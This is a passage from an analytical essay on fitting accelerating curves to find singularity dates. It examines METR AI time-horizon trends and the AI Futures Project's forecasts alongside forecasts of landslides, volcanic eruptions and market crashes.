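The likelihood measures how probable the data are under the fitted curve, and a lower BIC is better. The piecewise exponential beat the hyperbola in five of the six series, even though it has one more constant. The double exponential scored worse than the hyperbola in four. These differences were all too small to settle the ranking, although the curves diverge widely within a few decades after the last observation.

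The evidence for acceleration is therefore much stronger than the evidence for a singularity. Nagy and colleagues preferred not to forecast with the piecewise curve, because a model that allows one unexplained change of pace gives no reason to rule out others. They also warned that fits to past data are unreliable guides to future performance, even when extra constants are penalized.

Their appendix suggests a mechanism in which an innovation needs many separate advances and is complete only when the last of them arrives. If F(t) is the probability that this has happened by date t, they take the cost of the technology to be −log F(t) and its performance to be one divided by the cost. If every advance is certain to arrive by some date, F reaches 1, the cost falls to zero and performance becomes infinite. Without such a deadline, growth is exponential or slower. This explains how a singularity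 could arise mathematically, but it assumes the deadline and the link between probability and cost.

Later research describes long-term progress in individual technologies as exponential. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) cites eleven studies for this view, including the 2013 work by Nagy's group, and treats S-shaped curves as short segments of noisy exponentials. The two findings may be compatible. If each technology improves at a constant rate but successive technologies improve faster, a record that spans several of them will accelerate, as Hanson's sum of exponentials does.

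### METR's time horizons on two error scales

In August 2025, METR published a time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5. The LessWrong post then claimed that a hyperbola fitted METR's measurements better than an exponential. It gave singularity dates from November 2025 to December 2027, depending on the power k. If the claim had been right, AI systems would soon have been able to complete software tasks of any length.

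Another LessWrong user, gjm, checked the code and found that the post had fitted the hyperbola to the raw time horizons but the exponential to their logarithms, then compared both curves with the raw values. A fit to logarithms can miss the large recent values by a lot, so the exponential was bound to do badly in that comparison. The table gives the total squared errors that gjm calculated.

| Fitted to | Exponential | Hyperbola |
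|---|---|---|
| Raw values | 0.107 | 0.209 |
| Logarithms | 1.29 | about 6.9 |

The post had compared 0.209 with 1.29, but within either row, the exponential fits better. The post's author added the correction to the post. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* uses logarithms of METR's time horizons, which avoids giving a few recent models most of the influence.

The dates look much like what exponential data would produce. The exponential that gjm fitted to the raw values grows at a continuous rate of 1.84 a year, doubling every four and a half months. By the k/r rule, each increase of 1 in the power should add 1/1.84 years, or 198 days, to the date. The intervals between the post's five dates are 181, 193, 195 and 196 days. A real hyperbola with the same recent growth rate could give similar intervals, so the dates don't rule one out, but they add little information beyond the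 growth rate.

A power of 3 gave 15 November 2026, two days after von Foerster's date for world population. The earliest date, 6 November 2025, was clearly wrong, because Claude Opus 4.5, released later that month, had a finite horizon of about five hours. The second date, 6 May 2026, has also passed, but that date and the later ones are harder to check. In May 2026 METR warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, roughly the level the best model it had tested had already reached.

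gjm also tried other curves. A double exponential was almost indistinguishable from the exponential by eye but predicted much faster growth. An S-shaped curve fitted equally well by eye and predicted much slower growth. gjm therefore recommended the exponential only for short-term forecasts.

### A horizon measured against people

METR usually measures time horizons at a fixed success rate, such as 50%. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes comparing AI systems with the people who tried the same tasks. Under this definition, a model's horizon is the task length below which it succeeds more often than those people did.

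Success rates fall with task length for people and models alike. If the log-odds of success are a − b · log(length), with subscripts M for the model and P for people, the two lines meet where

log(length) = (a_M − a_P) / (b_M − b_P)

Models already do better than people on short tasks, so a_M is larger than a_P. As b_M falls to b_P, the denominator approaches zero and the horizon becomes infinite. The model then does better than people on tasks of every length, even though both may almost always fail at very long ones.

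The post compares curves using Akaike weights, which measure the support for each model after a penalty for extra constants and add up to 1. For METR's 50% horizon, the two curves are nearly tied, with 0.55 for the exponential and 0.45 for the hyperbola. For the human-relative horizon, the exponential gets 0.01 and the hyperbola 0.99. This second hyperbola gives a singularity on 2 September 2026. Assuming stronger human performance on long tasks moves the date to 28 December 2026 or 16 April 2027. Extrapolating b_M by itself, from much noisier data, gives about 2029.

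A weight of 0.99 exaggerates the evidence. The post leaves out GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of doubts about their measurements, and says the weights are quite sensitive to which models it includes. An addendum reports that Claude Opus 4.5 had effectively caught up with the human b, which would make its horizon close to infinite well before September 2026. An infinite horizon would mean only that the model's success rate fell no faster with task length than that of METR's participants. Those participants had an estimated success rate of 22% on 16-hour tasks, and METR considers them poorly motivated for long work.

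### Four curves that fit equally well

METR first estimates a horizon for each model and then fits a trend through the horizons. A 2026 reanalysis, *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, instead estimates everything together from the results on individual tasks. It uses a method from educational testing that gives each model an ability and each task a difficulty, so tasks that take people equally long can differ in difficulty.

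Ability in this analysis corresponds to the logarithm of the time horizon, so a straight line in ability means the horizon grows exponentially. The other three curves are a quadratic, a power law and an S-shaped curve with a ceiling. The table gives the average dates when the 50% horizon reaches one month and 125 years.

| Ability over time | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 |
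| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| S-shaped curve | almost never | almost never |

All four curves fit the existing measurements about equally well. The reanalysis checks this by predicting each result from the others. This is a weaker test than holding out the latest models, because the fit still includes other results from the same period. It can reveal a curve that describes the record badly, but it is little help in predicting which curve will forecast best.

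The analysis also included a curve with a finite singularity date. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a set of probabilities chosen before seeing the data, and uses the data to revise it. Here the data hardly changed the probabilities for the singularity date, so the resulting date mostly reflects the analyst's starting assumption.

Thomas Kwa of METR commented that the more unusual curves would probably fit badly if the analysis went back to GPT-2 in 2019. The analyst added the earlier models and again found little difference in fit between the curves. But the longer record has a visible kink shortly before Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and none of the smooth curves follows it well. A change from one exponential to a faster one is therefore a serious alternative here too, although the analyst did not fit that model.

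Errors in the task lengths could also create false curvature. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), people had completed only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR estimated the length of the rest. If those estimates were twice the true lengths, models' measured horizons would gain an extra doubling, unrelated to progress, as they began to pass these tasks. At the reanalysis's doubling time of 4.3 months, the trend would seem to jump ahead by about four months.

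### When each doubling takes less time than the last

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, built a singularity into some of its forecasts. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research. It used an accompanying model to forecast the arrival of a "superhuman coder", a system that can do any coding task the best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. In 40–45% of the model's simulations, each doubling of the 80% time horizon took 10% less time than the one before, so the horizon would become infinite at a finite date.

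If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, all the doublings together take ten times as long as the first. The model's first doubling took about 4.5 months, so the horizon became infinite after about 45 months, even without assuming that AI speeds up research.

| Each doubling shorter by | All doublings take | With a first doubling of 4.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 6.7 times the first | 30 months |
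| 10% | 10 times | 45 months |
| 8% | 12.5 times | 56 months |
| 5% | 20 times | 90 months |
| 1% | 100 times | 37.5 years |
| 0% | no limit | never |

A small shortening of doubling times is hard to detect. After three doublings, an eightfold increase in the horizon, the version with 10% shortening has taken 12.2 months and the exponential 13.5, a difference of less than six weeks.

titotal, a computational physicist who writes under a pseudonym, published a long critique of the model in June 2025. Its most striking example concerned the starting point. With the same first doubling time and the same shortening, the singularity date doesn't change if the initial horizon is a nanosecond instead of 15 minutes.

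AI Futures answered in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* that the doubling time should depend on the current horizon. A system with a much shorter horizon would be at an earlier point on the same curve, where doublings take longer. A 15-nanosecond horizon is about 36 halvings below a 15-minute one. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, the first doubling from 15 nanoseconds would last 16 years and the singularity would be about 160 years away. This answers the objection because the growth rate changes along a hyperbola, so a forecaster who lowers the starting horizon must also lengthen the first doubling. The date still depends on how much shorter each doubling gets, which nobody has measured well.

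The original model gave several reasons for the shortening:

- METR's horizons had doubled every 3.5 months in 2024–25, compared with 7 months over 2019–25. titotal replied that this could be a temporary burst or a new, faster exponential. AI Futures now agrees that the speed-up is weak evidence.
- Companies were releasing models sooner after training them. titotal pointed out that this makes progress look faster than it is. If an early model waited seven months for release and a recent one waited one month, the two were six months further apart than their release dates suggest. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, agreed to remove the argument.
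- Longer tasks may require few new skills. AI Futures argues that going from a one-month task to a two-month task mostly requires better planning and error correction, which help with every long task. titotal doubted this because AI systems learn from examples, and there are far fewer examples of year-long projects than of short ones.
- A system that beats people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. If computing power and better algorithms can produce such a system after a finite amount of progress, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially.

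AI Futures' reply relies most on the argument from infinite horizons, but that argument depends on why systems fail at long tasks. If a system has a 0.1% chance of a fatal error in each hour's worth of a task, it succeeds 80% of the time at tasks of about 223 hours. Cutting the error rate tenfold makes this horizon ten times longer, but the horizon stays finite unless the error rate reaches zero. AI Futures considers a finite horizon for superhuman systems less likely but possible. Even if the horizon eventually becomes infinite, growth could remain nearly exponential until shortly before then.

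titotal also fitted two curves with three constants each to METR's data. One had doublings that shortened by 8.4% each time, and the other had a growth rate that rose steadily. The difference in fit was negligible, but by 2030 one horizon was infinite and the other was a few months. AI Futures liked this part of the critique and agreed that many different curves fit the record.

Running the model backwards in time gave a clearer result. titotal found that the version in which doubling times shorten did not match METR's earlier measurements. AI Futures traced much of the mismatch to a bug in how the code calculated AI's effect on research speed. With the bug fixed, that version matched the past much better and the exponential version matched it worse. The forecasters admitted that they had been lucky, because they had not run this check before publishing. Fixing the bug delayed the median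 forecast for the arrival of a superhuman coder by about nine months. All the corrections together moved that median from August 2027 to November 2029 under Lifland's assumptions.

### The newer AI Futures model

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (December 2025) keeps the shortening but applies it to effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in algorithms. Each doubling of the horizon needs less progress in effective compute than the last. The median shortening is 8% per doubling instead of 10%. If investment or chip production slows, the singularity moves later.

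Lifland chose this figure largely by judgement. He estimated how hard successive doublings would be without looking at what his answers implied for the model. Those estimates suggested that the formula accelerates too much at short horizons relative to long ones, but he found no equally simple formula that worked better. Shortening each doubling by much more, such as 30%, matched past measurements poorly.

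The new model predicted a superhuman coder in 2032, compared with 2027 or 2028 in the old one. AI Futures attributes most of the difference to a better treatment of how AI speeds up research before it can fully automate coding. Forecasts have since moved earlier. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. A company reaches this milestone when it would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports slightly shorter timelines and a revised model.

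The shortening still has a large effect. When a commenter on titotal's critique removed it from the December model, the horizon grew exponentially with effective compute and the automated coder did not arrive until 2042 in the model.

METR's measurements are too imprecise to detect shortening of this size over a few doublings. With a doubling time of 4.3 months, an 8% reduction shortens the next doubling by ten days. The upper limit on METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 is 2.3 times the estimate, a gap equivalent to about five months of progress. The effect would be obvious over ten doublings, because the tenth would take two months instead of 4.3. But ten doublings from 16 hours would bring the horizon to about 16,000 hours, or eight years of full-time work, and METR would need tasks of that length to measure it.

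## Landslides, eruptions and market crashes: dates that could be checked

It took 66 years to check von Foerster's date, and METR's current tasks are too short to test most of the dates for AI. Engineers who monitor unstable slopes use the same extrapolation over days or months, so they soon see whether the slope falls. Volcanologists and some financial market researchers also fit curves that end at a fixed date. Results in these fields include clear successes, predicted dates that kept moving later, and accelerations that stopped without a landslide, eruption or crash.

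### The inverse-rate method

Before some slopes, rocks and volcanoes fail, the ground moves faster and faster or small earthquakes become more frequent. A common explanation is that each new crack shifts load onto intact rock, which then cracks sooner. The rate of movement grows hyperbolically, so forecasters plot its reciprocal and extend it to zero.

Fukuzono (1985), in *A Method to Predict the Time of Slope Failure Caused by Rainfall*, reported experiments on large model slopes of loamy and sandy soil. Artificial rain fell on each slope until it collapsed, while extensometers measured how far the surface had slipped. Shortly before the collapse, speed and acceleration followed a simple rule:

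dv/dt = a · v^α

Here v is the speed of the surface, and a and α are constants. This is the general growth equation applied to speed, with α equal to 1 + ε. In the experiments α was usually between 1.5 and 2.2. Solving the equation gives

1/v = [a(α − 1)(t* − t)]^(1/(α − 1))

When α is 2, the outer power is 1 and the reciprocal of the speed falls in a straight line to zero at t*.

Suppose a slope moves 10 millimetres a day on day 0 and 20 on day 10. A straight line through the reciprocals of these speeds reaches zero on day 20. The table shows when the formula becomes infinite for three values in Fukuzono's range.

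| α | Singularity date | Error of the straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | day 34 | 14 days too early |
| 2 | day 20 | none |
| 2.2 | day 18 | 2 days too late |

A mine loses some production if the predicted date is too early, but people can die if it is too late. New measurements can help forecasters judge which error is more likely, because the predicted date keeps moving later if α is below 2 and earlier if α is above 2.

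Fukuzono also gave a plot of speed divided by acceleration. This ratio equals (α − 1)(t* − t), so the plot is straight for any α above 1. However, acceleration is harder to measure than speed, because small errors in successive speeds can hide the difference between them.

In 1988 the volcanologist Barry Voight proposed the same equation for volcanoes, replacing the speed of a slope with the rate of any suitable warning signal, such as strain or the number of earthquakes. Bell, Naylor and colleagues (2011), in *Forecasting volcanic eruptions and other material failure phenomena*, note that the equation assumes constant stress and temperature. Heavy rain on a slope or a fresh supply of magma can break that assumption and change the date.

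No slope moves infinitely fast, but this barely changes the predicted date in the example. If the slope collapsed on reaching a metre a day, it would do so only about five hours before the line reached zero. Voight and Cornelius (1991), in *Prospects for eruption prediction in near real-time*, extended the reciprocal only to a level fixed in advance, which need not be zero.

### The Bingham Canyon slide

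On 10 April 2013, about 145 million tonnes of rock and mine waste slid into the Bingham Canyon copper mine in Utah. It was probably the largest landslide ever inside a mine, and nobody was hurt.

Mine staff had detected the movement by early February, according to *Inside Bingham Canyon, N. American mining's largest, most successful landslide* (Kosich, 2013). They tracked it with radar, extensometers and prisms (reflectors whose positions are surveyed repeatedly). Brad Ross, who led the mine's geotechnical planning, later wrote that the team predicted the failure two months ahead, according to the American Geophysical Union's blog (AGU, 2017). By 10 April the slope was moving two inches (about five centimetres) a day. The mine evacuated everyone from the area around and below it, and the first slide came at 9:30 that evening.

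Williams, Ross and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of historic InSAR monitoring data prior to the Manefay Slide*, credit the accurate timing to several independent instruments that staff could check against one another. Their paper gives no series of predicted dates, so outsiders can see that the evacuation was well timed but not how far the estimates moved during the two months before it.

The mine's engineers were much less successful at predicting the size of the slide. They had misunderstood how the slope would fail, and the debris travelled further than they expected and destroyed heavy equipment. A singularity date extrapolated from a slope's speed doesn't indicate how much rock will fall or how far it will go.

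The acceleration was not continuous either. Williams and colleagues later examined 92 satellite radar images taken between 2008 and 2013 and found that the slope was already moving in 2008, slowed slightly for about two years, and sped up again from August 2010. The images couldn't have replaced the instruments in the mine, because winter conditions and the high speed of the ground obscured the final acceleration.

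### A slope that fell and one that slowed down

In 1963 a mountainside at Vaiont in northern Italy fell into a reservoir. *Slider-Block Friction Model for Landslides* reports that when researchers later plotted the reciprocal of the mountainside's speed, the points for every monitored position lay roughly on a straight line. *Towards Landslide Predictions* finds that a friction model would have given good estimates of the date up to 20 days before the collapse. A newer friction model in *Spring-block friction model for landslides* (2024), fitted to part of the record, predicts the collapse only two or three days late.

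These are good results, but they come from hindsight. The friction model also has two regimes, an unstable one that leads to collapse and a stable one that doesn't. For some positions at Vaiont, the best fit indicated the unstable regime, but a stable version fitted the speeds almost as well. A forecaster in 1963 could therefore have estimated the date of a collapse well without being sure that the slope would collapse.

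La Clapière, a slope in the French Alps, accelerated from 1983 to 1988 but then slowed down. *Towards Landslide Predictions* places it in the stable regime, but its model did not explain the slowdown without a change in the friction constants.

Studies that include only slopes that collapsed can't measure how often slopes accelerate without collapsing. Suppose engineers watch 1,000 moving slopes and ten collapse within a year, all after accelerating. If 5% of the others also accelerate before slowing down, treating acceleration as a warning produces about 50 false alarms and ten correct ones. A study of the ten collapses would find no false alarms, although five out of six alarms were false.

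### Why straight lines gave early dates

Bell and colleagues wrote in 2011 that nobody had formally evaluated the inverse-rate method, although many studies had applied it to past events. They first tested it on simulated sequences that followed Voight's equation and failed on day 1,000, with a small random error added to every measured rate.

In all 200 sequences in the first test, the usual straight-line fit gave a date that was too early throughout the last third of the record. The second test used 1,000 simulated sequences of strain and of earthquakes, with forecasts made on days 750, 850 and 950. The straight-line fit again gave an average date that was too early, and the individual dates were widely scattered.

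Taking reciprocals produces most of this bias. Suppose the true rate is 1 and two measurements give 0.5 and 1.5. Their average is correct, but their reciprocals, 2 and 0.67, average 1.33 instead of 1. If the true rate is 10 and the measurements are 9.5 and 10.5, the reciprocals average 0.1003, very close to the correct 0.1. Measurement errors therefore raise the early part of the line more than the late part, which makes the line too steep.

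Bell and colleagues avoided the problem by fitting the curve to the rates themselves. They assumed a normal distribution for errors in strain and a Poisson distribution for earthquake counts. The average error was then close to zero in both kinds of simulation, although the dates estimated from earthquake counts remained more scattered.

Only three of the sequences were real. Two came from laboratory experiments in which sandstone slowly cracked under load, and the new method gave better dates for both. The third was the run of earthquakes before Etna's eruption in September 1989. Both methods gave dates that were too early for the eruption, and the straight line routinely gave a date that had already passed when the forecast was made.

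Even this comparison relied partly on hindsight, because for one of the sandstone experiments Bell and colleagues took the exponent from the whole sequence, including its end. A forecaster working before the failure would have had to guess the exponent or estimate it from less data. Bell and colleagues also recognised that their method still needed testing on events whose dates nobody knew in advance.

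Measurement noise makes early estimates even less reliable. Ariyarathna and Sasahara (2023), in *Data Extraction Method for Better Failure Time Prediction of Landslides*, explain that small errors in measured displacement cause large fluctuations in the reciprocal of speed. If each position is accurate to one millimetre, the distance moved in a day has an error of about 1.4 millimetres. That error is larger than the daily movement of a slope travelling one millimetre a day, but only about 3% of the five centimetres a day reached at Bingham Canyon.

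### From past eruptions to real-time forecasts

Voight and Cornelius showed in hindsight how the method "might have been used" to predict two episodes of lava-dome growth at Mount St Helens and two explosive eruptions at Redoubt in Alaska. Grasso and Zaliapin (2004), in *Predictability of volcano eruption*, complain that most studies of eruption prediction stop at a single success and don't measure how reliable the proposed method is.

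They recommend error diagrams, which plot the share of eruptions missed against the share of time spent on alert. A permanent alert misses no eruptions but is useless. Random alerts covering 30% of the time catch about 30% of eruptions, so a useful method has to catch clearly more. A list of successful dates leaves out both the missed eruptions and the time spent on alert.

Boué, Lesage and colleagues (2015), in *Real-time eruption forecasting using the material Failure Forecast Method*, developed a Bayesian version of the method for use during volcanic unrest. Aji, Taisne and Chardot, in *Forecasting the onset of volcanic eruptions using the increase in seismicity*, write that the method has had "varying degrees of success". They note that the usual explanation attributes the increase in earthquakes to growing fractures. If rising magma produces some of the signal directly, the equation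 may fit for a different reason, and the exponent from rock experiments may not apply.

*Primary creep encodes time to failure across laboratory and natural systems* (2026) links the date of failure to primary creep, the early stage in which deformation slows before it later accelerates. Another approach adds waves to the accelerating curve and is best known for its use in financial markets.

### Market bubbles

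Didier Sornette, who with Johansen predicted a population singularity in 2052, has also tried to date the end of market bubbles. In his theory, investors imitate one another, so rising prices attract buyers. Their purchases push prices up further, and the price grows faster than exponentially. *Diagnosis and Prediction of Tipping Points in Financial Markets* (2010), by his group, adds that better-informed investors compete with these buyers, which makes the price swing around the trend.

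The model is the log-periodic power law singularity, or LPPLS. It has the same seven constants and shortening waves as the formula that Johansen and Sornette fitted to population, but its exponent is between 0 and 1. The fitted price therefore stays finite at the critical date, while its rate of increase becomes infinite. That date is when the bubble is most likely to end, in "a violent crash or gentle deflation". Because a slow decline can count as a success, the forecast is harder to refute than a forecast of a crash.

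Sornette's group has made forecasts before the event. *Bubble Diagnosis and Prediction of the 2005-2007 and 2008-2009 Chinese stock market* (2009) claims two successes in China and earlier ones for British house prices in 2004, American house prices in 2006 and oil in 2008. *Diagnosis and Prediction of Tipping Points in Financial Markets* reports highly significant results from error diagrams for data outside the original fit.

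Five successes are impressive only if there were few other forecasts. If each forecast has a 20% chance of being right by luck, five out of five would be right about once in 3,000 attempts, but five out of 25 would be the average result.

At least one prominent forecast failed. In 2002 Sornette and Wei-Xing Zhou predicted that share prices would keep following a downward pattern of waves, which they called an antibubble. The economists Thomas Lux and Barkley Rosser cited this failure as evidence that Sornette's group could not forecast crashes. The group replied that predicting the end of a bubble is different from extrapolating an antibubble, so the two kinds of forecast should have separate success rates.

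Separating the two categories is reasonable if forecasters define them beforehand. But both forecasts extend a pattern of shrinking or stretching waves beyond the data, so a failure in one is some evidence against the other. Separating them after the failure also improves the record of the remaining category.

The most direct criticism is about how the formula is fitted to prices. Bree and Joseph, in *Testing for financial crashes using the Log Periodic Power Law mode* (2010), applied it to Hong Kong's Hang Seng index. They object to fitting seven constants to such noisy prices, and point out that the apparent shift in the waves over time depends on which stretch of data the analyst searches. Some patterns that look like warnings are followed by a gentle fall or even a larger rise. They also mention two crash predictions published in advance, one right and one wrong.

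Researchers on Sornette's side later partly agreed about the dates. Filimonov and colleagues replaced unstable single dates with intervals. According to *Diagnosis and Prediction of the 2015 Chinese Stock Market Bubble* (2019), Demos and Sornette tested how well the model locates the beginning and end of a bubble, and concluded in 2017 that the beginning is much easier to determine. The model may therefore be better at showing that a bubble exists than at giving investors a date to sell.

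Studies that start from known crashes can't settle whether the model can predict crash dates. *Universal Dynamics of Financial Bubbles in Isolated Markets* (2025) applies the model to the Tehran stock market's 2020 crash and 2023 bubble. It also counts the 2020 fall in American shares among the model's successes, but attributes that crash to COVID. If the pandemic caused the crash, investors imitating one another can't have determined its date, though they may have made prices fragile. A good fit up to that date may therefore be a coincidence.

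### Axial Seamount

Axial Seamount, an underwater volcano about 500 kilometres off Oregon, erupted in 1998, 2011 and 2015. Instruments on the seabed measure how far the ground rises as magma collects below. Researchers forecast the 2015 eruption seven months ahead, within a one-year window, by assuming that the volcano would erupt once the ground had risen to about the same level as before.

This method extends the height of the seabed to a threshold instead of extending a reciprocal to zero, but its later forecast dates also shifted. *Axial Seamount* (Chadwick, Nooner and colleagues, 2021) reports that by January 2021 the seabed had regained about 2.1 of the 2.54 metres it lost in the 2015 eruption. The rest would take about two years at 20 centimetres a year and more than four at 10 centimetres. The researchers had to revise several forecast windows issued between 2019 and 2023 because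 inflation was slowing.

In 2024 the ground at Axial Seamount, an underwater volcano off Oregon, was rising by 20 to 25 centimetres a year, and on some days there were hundreds of earthquakes. *Axial Seamount is forecast to erupt sometime in 2025* reports that the team responded in July 2024 with a new forecast of an eruption before the end of 2025. The volcano did not erupt in 2025 (Science News, *An underwater volcano off Oregon didn’t erupt in 2025 after all*). Chadwick (2026) moved the date to the end of 2026 and admitted to "moving the goal posts again".

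The ground is now above its 2015 level, and Oregon State University has also raised the threshold it extrapolates to, from 20 to 30 centimetres above that level. At the 2024 rate of uplift, the extra 10 centimetres postpones the date by about five or six months.

Kilauea in Hawaii has been much easier to forecast over short periods than Axial. On 28 February 2025, its observatory expected the next episode of lava fountains between 4 and 6 March, and the episode began on 4 March. According to Oregon State University, forecasters at both volcanoes rely on a repeated pattern in how the ground moves. In early 2025 the pattern at Kilauea repeated within days or weeks, so forecasters could soon correct a mistake, but the last two intervals between eruptions at Axial were 13 years and four years.

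A newer experiment at Axial uses Sornette's formula and should leave less room for hindsight. Lei, Sornette and colleagues (2025), in *Axial Seamount Eruption Forecasting Experiment*, write that researchers had tested the formula on 109 landslides, eruptions and other geological events, but only in retrospect. Their experiment instead makes new forecasts about once a month:

1. The team fits the formula to the height of the seabed and to a measure of accumulated earthquake energy, using weekly data since the 2015 eruption.
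2. It estimates a range of dates in three ways, including the profile likelihood of Filimonov and colleagues.
3. It writes the forecast in a file, keeps the file secret and publishes a digital fingerprint. Any change to the file would produce a different fingerprint.
4. After the next eruption it will publish all the files, so anyone can compare them with the fingerprints.

If the fitted exponent is above 1, the team gives no date and concludes that no singularity is foreseeable in the current data. But the formula is still very flexible, with permitted wave frequencies that let each wave last anywhere from about a twelfth to almost four-fifths as long as the one before. All three ranges assume that the formula is right, so their agreement can't show that it is.

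The updated version of *Axial Seamount Eruption Forecasting Experiment* (2025) lists twelve sealed forecasts, issued between 8 November 2025 and 8 November 2026. Their accuracy is still unknown. The fingerprints will prevent anyone from hiding or rewriting a bad forecast, which is an improvement on most earlier work. However, the researchers plan to define a successful forecast only after they publish the files. They should have published that definition with the first fingerprint. Because all twelve forecasts concern the same eruption, they amount to only one test of the formula.

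### What makes a date reliable

The successful forecasts had advantages that the others lacked. This table compares four uses of a singularity date.

| Condition | Mine slope | Volcano | Stock market | World population or output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known mechanism | Good for timing, weaker for size | Partly known | Disputed | Disputed, and it changed |
| Dense data near the event | Yes | Yes, at a few volcanoes | Yes | No |
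| Past cases | Many slopes | Several eruptions at some volcanoes | Many booms and crashes | None |
| Observable failure | The slope falls | The volcano erupts | Prices fall, but the size is a matter of definition | No agreed event |

Share prices are far more numerous and accurate than measurements of a hillside, but they don't guarantee a reliable forecast, because investors can read the forecast and change their behaviour. If investors believe that a bubble will end in June, some will sell in May, which can change the date of the crash. A forecast has no effect on a hillside, so an engineer can keep updating the predicted date of a landslide without changing when it happens.

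A theory of the mechanism is also not enough when conditions change. A forecast based on the earlier rate of magma supply below Axial failed when that rate changed. Forecasts of world population had the same problem when parents began having fewer children. Engineers at a mine watch the slope closely enough to notice a change within hours and can delay evacuation until the danger is near, whereas a forecaster in 1960 was extrapolating 66 years ahead.

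Engineers can check how often slopes that accelerated in a certain way later fell, and how many days the predicted dates missed by. There is only one world history, so there are no past cases to show how often hyperbolic population growth leads to a transition at the calculated date. None of Kremer's isolated societies provides an example of a singularity date that came true.

There is also no agreed definition of failure for the world, since a "change of regime" could mean anything from collapse to much faster growth. Before using such a date, a forecaster would need to specify which of these outcomes counts and how soon it must happen.

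Modern population figures are good, so measurements close to the event are a smaller problem. But population has gone through only about one and a half doublings since 1960, while a slope's speed can double several times in the last weeks before it collapses, with instruments recording each doubling.

In the world population record, the closest equivalents to past cases are the three straight lines Nielsen fitted to the reciprocal of population. Population departed from each line decades or centuries before its singularity date. All three resemble the La Clapière slope, which accelerated for years and then slowed down.
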